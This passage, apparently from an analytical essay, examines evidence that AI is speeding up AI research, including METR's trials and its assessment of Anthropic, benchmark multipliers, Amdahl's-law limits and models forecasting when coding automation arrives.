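If the expert's final score after 40 hours was one the model had reached after 20, the multiplier is 40/20 = 2. Claude Opus 5.5's average multiplier across tasks and attempts was 2.3, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37. The model declined one of the eight tasks, but excluding that task for everyone barely changed the result. The comparison favored the experts, because it used the best of about three experts per task but averaged the model's six attempts. A run with Opus 5.5 cost $282, and an expert cost $9,123.

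The multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. Measured by their final scores after the full 40 hours, models have improved at a steady pace since 2023, doubling every 14.6 months. They are quickly getting better at reaching an expert's score with less computation, but only gradually better at exceeding it. The multiplier is the right measure for forecasting how much AI systems could save on experiments, while the final scores are more relevant to whether they could find improvements that people would miss.

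Jaffe and Sherburn also had another model sort 540 submissions by originality, from tuning a known recipe to inventing a new component. They found no inventions in these submissions or in about 1,600 further experiments from the most successful runs. The human experts invented nothing either. Of their submissions, 20% tuned a known recipe, 72% combined published methods and 8% modified one. The tasks evidently don't require invention, at least not within 40 hours, so the results don't support Clark's doubt or show whether AI is capable of invention.

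The experts still did some things better. The strongest first measured how much results varied between identical runs, then ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check the result. In a project lasting months, a researcher who mistakes noise for progress will base later work on false results.

Real research also seldom comes with a reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the multiplier of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks, the drop could be due to chance, and the experts had not tried these harder versions, so their results might have fallen too. Even so, the drop is a reason for forecasters to hesitate before applying the 2.3 to research where nobody has defined success in advance.

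Separating the two roles doesn't seem to have distorted the results. When Opus 4.8 did both jobs, its multiplier was 0.80, compared with 0.84 when it only planned. TasteVal is therefore good evidence that a system working alone can run a series of small experiments towards a given goal about as well as a strong researcher.

### Choosing the problem

In TasteVal, people choose the problem. People also chose it when Anthropic had a group of Claude agents study how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one, an open question in AI safety. Two researchers had spent about a week on the question and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best possible result. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000. They designed every experiment, but people had written the scoring rules.

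Anthropic has also tested models on smaller decisions about the direction of research. It collected 129 moments at which one of its researchers, working with Claude, had taken a detour. It showed various models the work up to that point and asked each what to do next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, then judged whether the model's suggestion was better than what the researcher had done. It preferred Opus 4.5's suggestion in 51% of cases and Mythos Preview's in 64%. Since Anthropic picked moments when people had gone wrong, the 64% doesn't mean that Mythos Preview had better judgement than the researchers. Nobody carried out the models' suggestions, so some might also have led to detours.

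Whole research proposals are harder still to judge, because experts disagree about them. For a test called TASTE, Anthropic collected 92 pairs of safety research proposals and recorded which proposal in each pair experienced researchers preferred. Although Anthropic looked for cases on which people agreed, it estimates that a human researcher would match the test's labels only 77% of the time.

Zhong, Xu, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, had six models write more than 90,000 proposals using only the literature available in 2025. They then compared the proposals with what researchers in the same fields published in 2026, rather than asking for opinions. The models anticipated the broad directions about as well as people did, but were far behind on specific approaches. The test measures how closely the models' ideas match those of the research community, which isn't quite the same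 as how good the ideas are, because a brilliant proposal that nobody else thought of would score badly.

### From the parts to the whole

Even if AI does most parts of research very fast, Amdahl's law limits the effect on the whole job. If a share f of the work becomes s times as fast, that share now takes f/s of the original time and the rest still takes 1 − f, so:

total speedup = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

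| Share of the work that AI speeds up | 3 times as fast | 10 times as fast | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 80% | 2.1 | 3.6 | 5 |
| 90% | 2.5 | 5.3 | 10 |
| 99% | 2.9 | 9.2 | 100 |

Automating 90% of the work gives at most a tenfold speedup, however fast the AI is. If Clark is right that AI can do all the engineering, and engineering is 80% of the job, research becomes at most five times as fast.

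One reply is that the share of work left to people also shrinks. If the next model raises the automated share from 90% to 95%, the maximum speedup doubles from 10 times to 20 times. At Anthropic, for example, human code review had become a bottleneck, and an automated reviewer now does some of it. In a retrospective test, the automated reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's website.

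Another reply is that people can reorganise the work. The formula assumes that the mix of tasks stays the same, but a team that can produce code with little effort has reason to change it. The team can run twenty rough experiments instead of spending a week deciding which one to run, substituting AI labour for scarce human judgement. Anthropic argues that even if Claude never develops good research taste, each researcher can steer far more work than before.

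Both replies are good reasons not to treat today's value of f as a permanent limit. But the last few percent of tasks may remain because they are hard to automate. Companies find it most difficult to train AI systems on tasks without a clear score, and the weaker results on open-ended requests and hidden scoring suggest this difficulty is real. Running twenty experiments instead of one also takes twenty times the computation, however fast the code is written. The formula is much more useful for estimating what a particular model can do for a company as it now works than for predicting the limit two years later.

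### Trials with people

An experiment can measure the total speedup directly, without estimates of f and s. In METR's first trial, which ran from February to June 2025, 16 experienced open-source programmers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI on. The programmers took 19% longer on those tasks than on the others, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. This result is now out of date because the tools of early 2025 were far weaker than today's.

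METR (2026) reported a follow-up in February. It began in August 2025 with 57 programmers, ten of them from the first trial, and covered more than 800 tasks.

| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval | Equivalent speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84 |
| Follow-up, returning programmers | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22 |
| Follow-up, new programmers | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04 |

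Both follow-up intervals include zero, so AI might have made no difference. METR thinks the real speedup was probably larger, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which made refusing easier.

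Suppose, for example, that AI saves 10% of the time on half of a programmer's tasks and 80% on the other half. If she submits only the first kind, the measured saving is 10%, but the real saving is 45%. METR doesn't think the bias was this extreme, since most tasks and programmers stayed in the trial.

Some programmers also worked on other things while an agent was running, so their recorded times were unreliable. METR considers the data only very weak evidence about the size of the speedup. METR's later pilot with newer and older Claude models assigned everyone the same task, so participants could not hold back the tasks that suit AI best. But assigned tasks may not resemble the ones people choose.

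### How far to trust self-reports

Surveys are cheaper than trials, and companies can run them on their own researchers. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median respondent said Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they would without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, including 71 researchers and 129 academics or PhD students. It asked separately about speed and value, which can differ. For example, AI might let a researcher build an interactive chart in an hour instead of two days, but the chart may hardly matter to her project. The median reported speedup was 3x, while the medians for three questions about value were between 1.4x and 2x.

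The time AI saves can greatly exceed the value it adds when the work was not worth doing without AI. In April 2026, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes to Anthropic's software that an engineer estimated would have taken a person four years. But the company had managed without those fixes, so they were presumably worth less than four years of an engineer's best work.

METR's first trial is the only study METR knows of that compares self-reports with measured effects for the same people and the same quantity. Tasks took the programmers about a fifth longer with AI, but afterwards they believed it had saved them about a fifth of the time, an average overestimate of 40 percentage points. In terms of speed, they thought AI had made them 1.27 times as fast when the true figure was 0.84, so they exaggerated by a factor of 1.5. Correcting the survey's threefold speedup by the same factor would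 make it twofold. This is only a rough idea of how wrong self-reports can be, because there is no particular reason to expect the same error with different people and much better tools.

The survey responses show signs of exaggeration. METR's own staff, who know about the earlier mistake, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR also examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. It could inspect the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated the increase. The sample may also be skewed, because only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and those who like AI may have been keener to answer.

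The direction of change is more believable than its size. Respondents estimated their value uplift at 1.3 for March 2025 and 2 for March 2026, and expected 2.5 for March 2027. The trials also moved from a slowdown towards a speedup, though with wide intervals. But respondents gave the 1.3 figure from memory, for a time when METR's trial had measured a slowdown, which is a reason to doubt that people can judge where their own trend started.

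Even a perfect measurement of uplift wouldn't show how well AI works alone. By the formula above, a total speedup of 3 could mean that AI does two-thirds of the work instantly without help and none of the rest. It could also mean that AI makes every task three times as fast but needs a person throughout. Distinguishing between these cases requires testing AI without human help, as PostTrainBench and METR's speedrun comparison do.

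## The measured pace of progress inside one company

Faster researchers don't guarantee faster progress, so forecasters want to measure how quickly a company's models improve. METR tried to measure this at Anthropic and published its assessment on 5 November 2026. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The staff interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training computation, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let METR use its models for free, mostly to analyse the data.

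Anthropic's staff use new models before the public does, and some are never released, so a chart of public releases shows progress late and with gaps. METR had scores for several unreleased models. It could date each model by when most of Anthropic's staff got access, as Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. METR didn't ask to try these models itself, so it relied on Anthropic's records.

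Anthropic could refuse individual requests and redact any non-public information from the published assessment. METR kept control of its methods and conclusions, and could disclose whether a finding depended on redacted information. Anthropic told METR it was removing confidential details that could help its competitors move faster. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

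### How much steeper the line became

In METR's main measurement, scores on AECI, Anthropic's capabilities index, rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. The pseudonymous analyst dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, puts the recent slope on METR's graph at about 29 points a year, which implies an earlier slope of about 15 points a year.

| Estimate | Pace since October 2025, relative to the earlier pace |
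|---|---|
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, alternative analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The range of 1.1 to 2.9 comes largely from assumptions about how the difficulty of the tests is distributed. Building a capabilities index requires assuming how much harder the newest tests are than the old ones, and a larger assumed gap gives more points to a model that passes the new tests. Brinsa reports that most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well, so the scores alone are compatible with almost no acceleration. METR's judgement that progress accelerated about twofold also relies on evidence that Anthropic redacted, and not everyone on the METR team agreed with that judgement.

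The ratio also depends on the earlier pace. Anthropic had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025, which could make the later increase look larger than it is. If its normal pace had been 18 points a year instead of 15, the later pace of 29 would be only 1.6 times as fast.

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4 it gets when it includes all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated how good its models were, which would exaggerate the later rise. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, in which case including the others distorts the comparison. The 1.4 figure is closer to the truth if the first explanation is right, and 1.9 is closer if the second is.

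METR's conclusion covers only well-specified tasks, where somebody can state the goal and grade the result. According to the summary of Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), Anthropic is developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year ago, which is a broader claim. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that it isn't clear how far the findings apply to more complex work. Earlier tests of research skill showed that AI systems do worst at such work, which an AI system would need to do to build its successor alone.

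### How METR arrived at 80%

Progress could have sped up for many reasons, but METR guesses that AI is responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. If progress is now twice as fast as before, AI would account for 0.8 of the extra 1.0, so AI alone would have made progress 1.8 times as fast. If progress is really only 1.3 times as fast, that figure falls to 1.24. The estimate of AI's contribution is therefore uncertain both because the measured acceleration is uncertain and because the 80% share is a guess.

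The 80% is a subjective judgement, not a calculated figure. METR was confident that Anthropic had not started to increase its training computation any faster than before, so the extra progress had to come from better methods. Methods can improve faster for several reasons, including AI assistance, more researchers, more computation for experiments and a new training technique.

METR's interviews gave some support to AI assistance as an explanation for the acceleration. One researcher said that people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now tried far more of them. But another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Hiring could explain some of the acceleration only if it sped up, because steady hiring was already part of the earlier trend. Under Tadepalli's formula, doubling the number of researchers relative to the old trend,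 with all of them equally good, would speed up progress by about 29%, a third of the measured increase.

Another possible explanation is computation for experiments, which Tadepalli thinks accounts for much of Anthropic's acceleration. METR confidently rules out computation for training models as the cause, but a company can keep that on trend while giving its researchers many more machines for experiments.

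The public can't see how METR got from this list of candidates to 80% because Anthropic redacted the reasons, as Cotra notes. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic's staff disagreed on how much of the speed-up came from AI. dprkay quotes an interview excerpt in which a researcher names a favoured explanation unrelated to AI, but Anthropic redacted what it was.

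METR's account also requires a coincidence. METR thinks that factors other than AI probably played a large part in the acceleration in late 2025, and that AI accounted for most of it by October 2026. If the acceleration was about twofold throughout, the other factors must have faded as fast as AI's contribution grew. In the spring, Redwood Research guessed that Mythos Preview was making Anthropic's staff only about 1.55 times as productive. By Tadepalli's formula and METR's growth rates, that would speed up overall progress by about 17%, far short of a doubling.

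A simpler possibility is that the pace kept rising. Dprkay suspects it was about 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026 and reached 2 only recently. The published estimates also rose. Mowshowitz reports about 1.7 in Anthropic's documentation for one of its Haiku models, and 1.9 once METR had included the newest internal models. But the errors in the scores are so large that a straight line and a gently rising curve would look much the same.

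The cause matters for Anthropic's safety policy because one of its thresholds applies when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible reason. In the public version of an August report, Anthropic said that AI had not yet sped up its research by a factor of 2. In the private version, it put its central estimate just below 2 and called exceeding 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. By early November, Anthropic was telling investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that models from July had already crossed an early warning threshold.

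Cotra, who works at METR but did not see the unredacted assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the twofold threshold. But METR compared the new pace with the average from March 2024 to October 2025, which may include a slow stretch. The policy's baseline is the fastest earlier rate, so the same scores would give a smaller ratio under the policy.

### Whether reasoning training arrived late

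OpenAI's models changed similarly more than a year earlier. Epoch AI found that the best score on its public index began to grow 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when companies turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. After METR published its assessment, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist broke the index down by company in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* and argued that the 2024 acceleration came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models showed no similar acceleration until late 2025, when their scores also began to rise roughly twice as fast.

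On this account, each company's pace of progress roughly doubled once, at different times. Nobody credited AI agents with OpenAI's acceleration, because the agents of 2024 were too weak to help much. Nostalgebraist therefore asks why Anthropic's later acceleration shouldn't have the same cause, namely large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning. If AI assistance had doubled the pace again across the industry, the best models should now be improving about four times as fast as before 2024.

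Epoch AI's scores for the best models from any company allow a rough check:

- From Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, the best score rose from 126.5 to 153.1, or about 15 points a year.
- From then until Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it rose to 162.5, or about 17 points a year.

That is an increase of about a tenth, not a second doubling. But given the errors in the individual scores, the later pace could have been anywhere from about 10 to 24 points a year. The comparison also ends in June, so it leaves out the models that would show any recent acceleration most clearly.

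METR's findings do little to rule out nostalgebraist's explanation. METR accepts that other factors probably mattered in late 2025. It excludes faster growth in training computation, but a company can move computation into reinforcement learning without increasing the total any faster. A year of sustained progress doesn't favour AI assistance either, because OpenAI's slope also stayed steep after 2024.

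METR saw Anthropic's data on reinforcement learning and still credited AI with most of the current acceleration, which counts against nostalgebraist's argument. METR's judgement deserves considerable weight because its team had eleven weeks of access, but even with all the data, it is hard to separate the effects of several causes that grew together. Readers who can't see the evidence could reasonably put AI's share of the acceleration well below 80%.

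A delayed improvement can easily look like AI speeding up research, as a dispute about OpenAI shows. On 24 November, METR published an analysis of a jump in how well OpenAI's models predict text after pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training. Replying in *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that public information explains most of the jump. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. A company that fixes a long-standing problem can apply a backlog of improvements and scale up quickly, so its progress looks sudden even if people made every discovery at the usual pace. Gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but thinks METR should have considered it first.

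### A larger model, or more practice on the tests

Mythos belongs to a larger class of models than Opus, previously Anthropic's largest, so the faster pace might be a one-time jump in scores. If scores had been rising 15 points a year, a single jump of 14 points would bring that year's gain to 29, the same as if the pace had nearly doubled. Scores from later models are needed to tell a one-time jump from a lasting increase in pace.

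METR responds that the newer unreleased models' scores kept rising along the steeper line, which makes a lasting change more plausible than a single jump. Dprkay accepts this but finds that a combination of the two also fits well. In one version, scores jump with Mythos and then rise 1.63 times as fast as before. In another, the faster growth starts ten weeks after staff got an early version of Mythos Preview, to give them time to benefit from it, and is 1.69 times the earlier rate. Allowing for a jump therefore leaves a smaller acceleration for AI assistance to explain.

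Companies can also raise their models' scores by training them on tasks like those in the tests. If Anthropic began to do more of this in late 2025, AECI would have risen faster without a matching improvement in the models' research ability. Nostalgebraist observed that the break also appears on Epoch's index, so Anthropic's choice of tests probably didn't produce the whole effect. But this kind of training could still have contributed to the break on both indexes, because companies can train for public benchmarks too. In Epoch AI's April analysis, the only measure that showed no acceleration was the one companies had not been training for.

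Dprkay points out that people design new benchmarks in response to what models can do, which might make progress on the index look like a series of straight lines whatever its true course.

### Why eight times the code is not eight times the progress

Anthropic's own figures on automation are more dramatic than METR's. Anthropic reports that the amount of code each engineer added per day was flat from 2021 to 2024, began to rise in 2025 and rose faster in 2026. By the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer was adding eight times as much as in 2024. Claude was writing over 80% of the company's new code by May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. On the most open-ended programming tasks, Claude succeeded in 76% of sessions in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months, although another copy of Claude judged whether it had succeeded.

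Anthropic says the eightfold figure is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, since it counts lines and not their quality. In a July note, METR (2026) gives three reasons why the code might be worth much less than it appears:

- AI may use more than twice as many lines as a person to do the same thing.
- Some of the code is low-stakes work that nobody would have written without AI, perhaps worth 5–20% as much per line as normal code.
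- Researchers may produce code that adds nothing to their research, for example because programming with AI is fun.

Suppose AI-written code takes twice as many lines to do the same work, so that eight times the code does four times the work. If half of that is extra work worth a tenth as much as the rest, the total value is 2 + 0.2, or 2.2 times the original. Even if the rest of a researcher's job also sped up 2.2 times, Tadepalli's formula would give progress only about 1.3 times as fast as before. If everything researchers do sped up eightfold, the formula would give 2.3 times. An eightfold increase in code is therefore consistent with either end of the dispute over Anthropic's pace.

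OpenAI's figures show a similar gap between code and research. *Grendel1209's Shortform* (Grendel1209, 2026) covers data that OpenAI published in November. Code per contributor had also risen about eightfold, but the number of experiments per researcher had nearly levelled off, which shows that people can write far more code without running many more experiments. Grendel1209 treats this as evidence against METR's conclusion, because OpenAI's models are not far behind Anthropic's and should give its researchers a comparable boost. The evidence is modest, since each experiment may have become larger or better chosen, and a shortage of computation could hold the number down at OpenAI but not at Anthropic.

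Staff opinions are also inconclusive. Anthropic employees voting with emoji in informal Slack polls said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast in October. METR treats this as very loose evidence. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff for its small sample, framing and coarse answer options. That survey had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

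Cotra notes that the poll's twelvefold gain is close to her own rough estimate that researchers may now need to be about ten times as productive to keep progress at double speed. But her estimate could be much too high or too low, and it assumes the twofold acceleration it would need to confirm, so its agreement with the poll adds little to METR's measurement.

### What the next year could show

Several of these explanations imply different scores for Anthropic's next models. The earlier slope was about 15 points a year and the recent one about 29, so the scores they project would be about 7 points apart after six months. Individual scores on Epoch's index are uncertain by two or three points either way, so a full return to the old pace should be visible by mid-2027.

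| Explanation for the faster pace | What to expect by late 2027 |
|---|---|
| AI assistance | AECI rises by more than 29 points a year as the models get better at research, and other companies with similar models speed up too |
| Late arrival of reasoning training | The pace stays near 29 points a year, then falls once reinforcement learning can't take a larger share of computation |
| A one-time jump from a larger model | The pace falls back towards 15 points a year |
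| Tuning to benchmarks | Scores rise much more slowly on new tests that companies have not trained for |

If the pace keeps rising, that would be the clearest sign that AI assistance is responsible, particularly if hiring and computation grow at the same rate as before. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, though Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding. Dprkay thinks reinforcement learning already uses so much of training computation that its share may be unable to double again. If so, its contribution to the pace should soon fade, and if the pace held up anyway, that would count against nostalgebraist's explanation.

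A steady 29 points a year would be harder to interpret. It could mean that reasoning training had permanently raised the pace, or that AI assistance was growing just fast enough to offset the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas.

A controlled trial could measure AI's contribution without relying on the slope. By Tadepalli's formula, AI would have to make researchers about 4.5 times as productive to make progress 1.8 times as fast on its own. METR's fixed-task design, which so far has compared only a newer Claude model with an older one, could test this. If Anthropic gave one group of researchers its best internal model for eight hours and another group no AI, the second group should need about 36 hours to reach the same result. If it needed only 16, AI would be doubling productivity, which is too little to account for most of a twofold acceleration. The task would have to include choosing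 and interpreting experiments, because a trial of programming alone would overstate the gain.

Anthropic could also help by publishing how its research staff, its computation for experiments and the share of training computation spent on reinforcement learning have changed since 2024. It could give these as ratios without describing its methods. If all three grew no faster after October 2025 than before, most of the explanations other than AI assistance would become much less likely.

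## Models that turn trends into arrival dates

To get a date from a trend, a forecaster chooses the level that counts as arrival and estimates how fast the trend will get there. The AI Futures Project's simplest model does this with three numbers. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) use today's coding uplift and its estimated growth rate to calculate when uplift will reach the level they expect at AC.

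### A date from three numbers

They extrapolate uplift minus 1. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the part above 1 is what AI adds. If that part keeps doubling at a steady pace:

months until AC = doubling time × log₂((uplift at AC − 1) / (uplift now − 1))

In August 2026, Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and an uplift of 20 at AC. The doubling applies to the uplift minus 1, which has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes log₂(19) = 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, which puts AC in May 2028. Each of the other rows below changes one of his three estimates.

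| Uplift now | Doubling time | Uplift at AC | Doublings needed | Months | AC arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 20 | 4.25 | 21 | May 2028 |
| 1.2 | 5 months | 20 | 6.6 | 33 | May 2029 |
| 4 | 5 months | 20 | 2.7 | 13 | September 2027 |
| 2 | 3.6 months | 20 | 4.25 | 15 | November 2027 |
| 2 | 5 months | 32 | 5.0 | 25 | September 2028 |

Kokotajlo's starting value of 2 is a compromise between differing estimates. METR measured between 1.04 and 1.2 in its follow-up trial, and he takes 1.04 as roughly a lower bound because many programmers who liked AI stayed out of the trial. Answers in a survey of Anthropic's staff averaged 4. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had privately estimated 1.7 for AI research labour as a whole, and the figure for coding alone is presumably higher.

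The doubling time comes mostly from Anthropic's surveys, in which coding uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The uplift in excess of 1 grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, so it doubled about every two months. But Mythos Preview scored above Anthropic's long-term trend. If it had arrived when the trend would have reached that score, the doubling time would have been about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo raised his estimate to 5 months out of respect for Lifland and Greenblatt, who thought growth was slower.

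Lifland and colleagues expect Anthropic's staff to overestimate their uplift, but argue that this affects the doubling time only if the bias has grown. That is true if people exaggerate the part of their speed multiplier above 1 by a constant factor, but not if they exaggerate the whole multiplier. In METR's first trial, programmers overstated their speed by a factor of 1.5. Dividing the survey answers by 1.5 lowers the starting figure from 1.25 to 0.83 and the later one from 4 to 2.7. A starting figure of 0.83 would mean that AI was slowing people down, so there would have been no gain to double.

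The choice of uplift threshold matters less. In the median case, the group's full model has an uplift of 32 when AC arrives, and using that as the threshold instead of 20 delays AC by less than four months. With time horizons, by contrast, Kokotajlo has wondered whether AC requires a horizon of one month or 100 years. Those are ten doublings apart, which would take more than four years at five months per doubling. This uncertainty is the main reason the group now prefers to extrapolate uplift.

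### METR's simple model

The three-parameter model has no feedback, so faster coding never speeds up the arrival of better AI. METR's model of February 2026 adds it. Thomas Kwa built the model in about 15 hours as a simpler alternative to the AI Futures Project's, with eight parameters instead of 33. It has two main equations:

S′ = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

f = σ(v × ln(C × S / E))

In the first equation, S is the efficiency of AI software and S′ is how fast it is increasing. L is the number of human researchers, C is the amount of computation and f is the share of research tasks that AI has automated. Automation multiplies the researchers' effective labour by 1/(1 − f). The exponents α and ζ set how much extra labour and computation help, and β sets how quickly improvements get harder to find. Once software is twice as efficient, a company needs twice as much research to keep the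 same percentage growth if β is 1, but no extra research if β is 0.

The second equation converts effective compute, C × S, into the automated share. σ is the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), and E is the effective compute at which AI automates half the tasks. The equation is easier to follow when rearranged:

f / (1 − f) = (C × S / E)^v

The left side is the ratio of automated tasks to tasks that still need people. It is 1 at 50% automation, 9 at 90% and 99 at 99%. The parameter v sets how quickly this ratio rises. Under METR's range for v, effective compute has to grow between 4.5-fold and 67-fold to raise automation from 50% to 73%.

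METR assumed that AI had automated between 25% and 50% of tasks in January 2026. It also assumed that human labour would double every year until 2029 and then grow by 10% a year, and that the growth of computation would also slow after 2029. METR ran the model many times, drawing the uncertain parameters at random from their ranges, and the median date for 99% automation was in mid to late 2032.

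In a hand calculation using the middle of METR's ranges, the ratio starts at 0.6 and has to reach 99, a 165-fold increase, which requires effective compute to grow about two-million-fold. At 13-fold a year, that would take 5.7 years, until autumn 2031. METR's median is about a year later, so in its model the slower growth of inputs and the increasing difficulty of improvements outweigh the feedback from automation. The feedback is weak because α is small. If α is 0.2, automating 90% of tasks makes people's effort go ten times as far but multiplies research output by only 10^0.2, or about 1.6.

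The same calculation gives the end of 2028 with METR's most optimistic value of v and mid-2034 with its most pessimistic one. METR also found in its own tests that v and β affected the date most. Kwa concluded that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it. But he describes his inputs as educated guesses, drawn from other forecasting models and from asking around. His model therefore agrees with the others partly because some of its inputs came from them. He wanted to test the model on data from before 2026, but AI had automated too little research by then for the test to mean much.

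### How the AI Futures Model works

Kwa's model treats coding and research taste as one skill, but the AI Futures Project's full model, described in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), separates them. The full model is also a feedback loop. Effective compute determines how much of the coding AI can do, which affects how quickly researchers can set up experiments. Computing power limits how many experiments they can run, and research taste determines how much they learn from each one. The results make software more efficient, which increases effective compute. In August 2026, the group added a delay, because a better training method helps only after a company has trained a new model with it.

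The model has three stages. The first ends at AC. In the second, coding no longer limits progress, which depends increasingly on computation for experiments and on how well people or AI systems choose them. Kokotajlo estimates that the best researchers get about four times as much out of each experiment as the median researcher. SAR arrives when AI chooses experiments as well as the best researchers do. The time from AC to SAR depends on how well AI already chooses experiments at AC, how fast it improves and how much automated coding speeds up the work.

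In the third stage, AI does all the research, and better taste leads to better AI, which has better taste. This loop accelerates if taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find. With Lifland's median settings in the December 2025 version, each doubling of research speed would take 20% longer than the last if taste were the only thing improving. In 38% of his simulations, each doubling took less time than the last. The model can therefore produce either a jump to superintelligence within months or a burst of progress that fades until companies add more computation.

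The AI Futures Project's model can also reach full automation, which METR's model can't. Its S-shaped curve for coding levels off at 105% instead of 100%, so AI finishes automating coding at a definite level of capability. Kwa calls the 105% somewhat arbitrary, and the choice might matter. If METR's equation had this ceiling, with a middle value of v and 13-fold growth in effective compute, lowering the ceiling from 105% to 101% would delay full automation by about 1.8 years. No experiment can determine the right ceiling before AI has automated nearly everything. The AI Futures Project says that only some of the model's parameters rest on data and the rest are intuitive guesses.

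### Three ways to set the threshold for AC

The loop shows how effective compute will grow, but the group also has to decide how much effective compute AC requires. It has three methods for doing this, which it calls anchors.

- **Time horizon.** The forecaster chooses the horizon an AI system would need for AC, then extends METR's trend to find the effective compute that goes with it.
- **Coding uplift.** The forecaster estimates today's uplift and its doubling time, much as in the three-parameter model.
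- **Revenue.** The leading company's revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the ECI. The forecaster guesses how much revenue that company would have on reaching AC.

Until August 2026, the group used only time horizons, and its dates depended heavily on whether each doubling gets easier. Kwa found that this setting could move AC by about two decades. In December 2025, Kokotajlo's model put AC in 2029. When he assumed that every doubling was equally hard, the date moved to 2034. When he also used the faster doubling time seen since 2024, about four months, it moved back to 2030.

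The choice of required horizon also had a large effect. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for AC from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both had cut their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months, Kokotajlo to 4 and Lifland to 4.5. Kokotajlo had also lowered the 80% horizon he thought AC required from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Measurements of horizons can't settle what AC requires, but this change alone removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at his new rate.

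By August, the three anchors gave similar dates for AC. Kokotajlo found this striking because he had guessed the parameters without working out what dates they would give, and it made him somewhat more confident in the result.

The agreement between the three dates is weaker evidence than it looks. Each anchor sets only the threshold, and all three use the same forecast of growth in effective compute. If it grows more slowly than the group expects, all three dates will be later. The same people also chose the parameters for each anchor, and the group accepts that they may have unconsciously favoured values that confirmed their existing views. Lifland had seen the results of the simple uplift model before he chose his uplift parameters.

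Suppose each anchor's date has a typical error of 12 months. Averaging three dates would reduce the error to about 7 months if the errors were independent, but only to about 11 months if they had a correlation of 0.8.

The spread among the three forecasters' all-things-considered forecasts for AC from August suggests how much the model leaves to judgement. These forecasts assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible.

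| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

They had the same model and largely the same evidence. Their early dates are five months apart and their late ones 40 years apart.

### The revision of November 2026

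Less than three months later, METR's assessment of Anthropic implied faster progress than the model had forecast. Lifland and colleagues calculated that, if METR was right, AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate. In August, the model had put the chance of an acceleration that large by November at less than 4%, even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive of the three.

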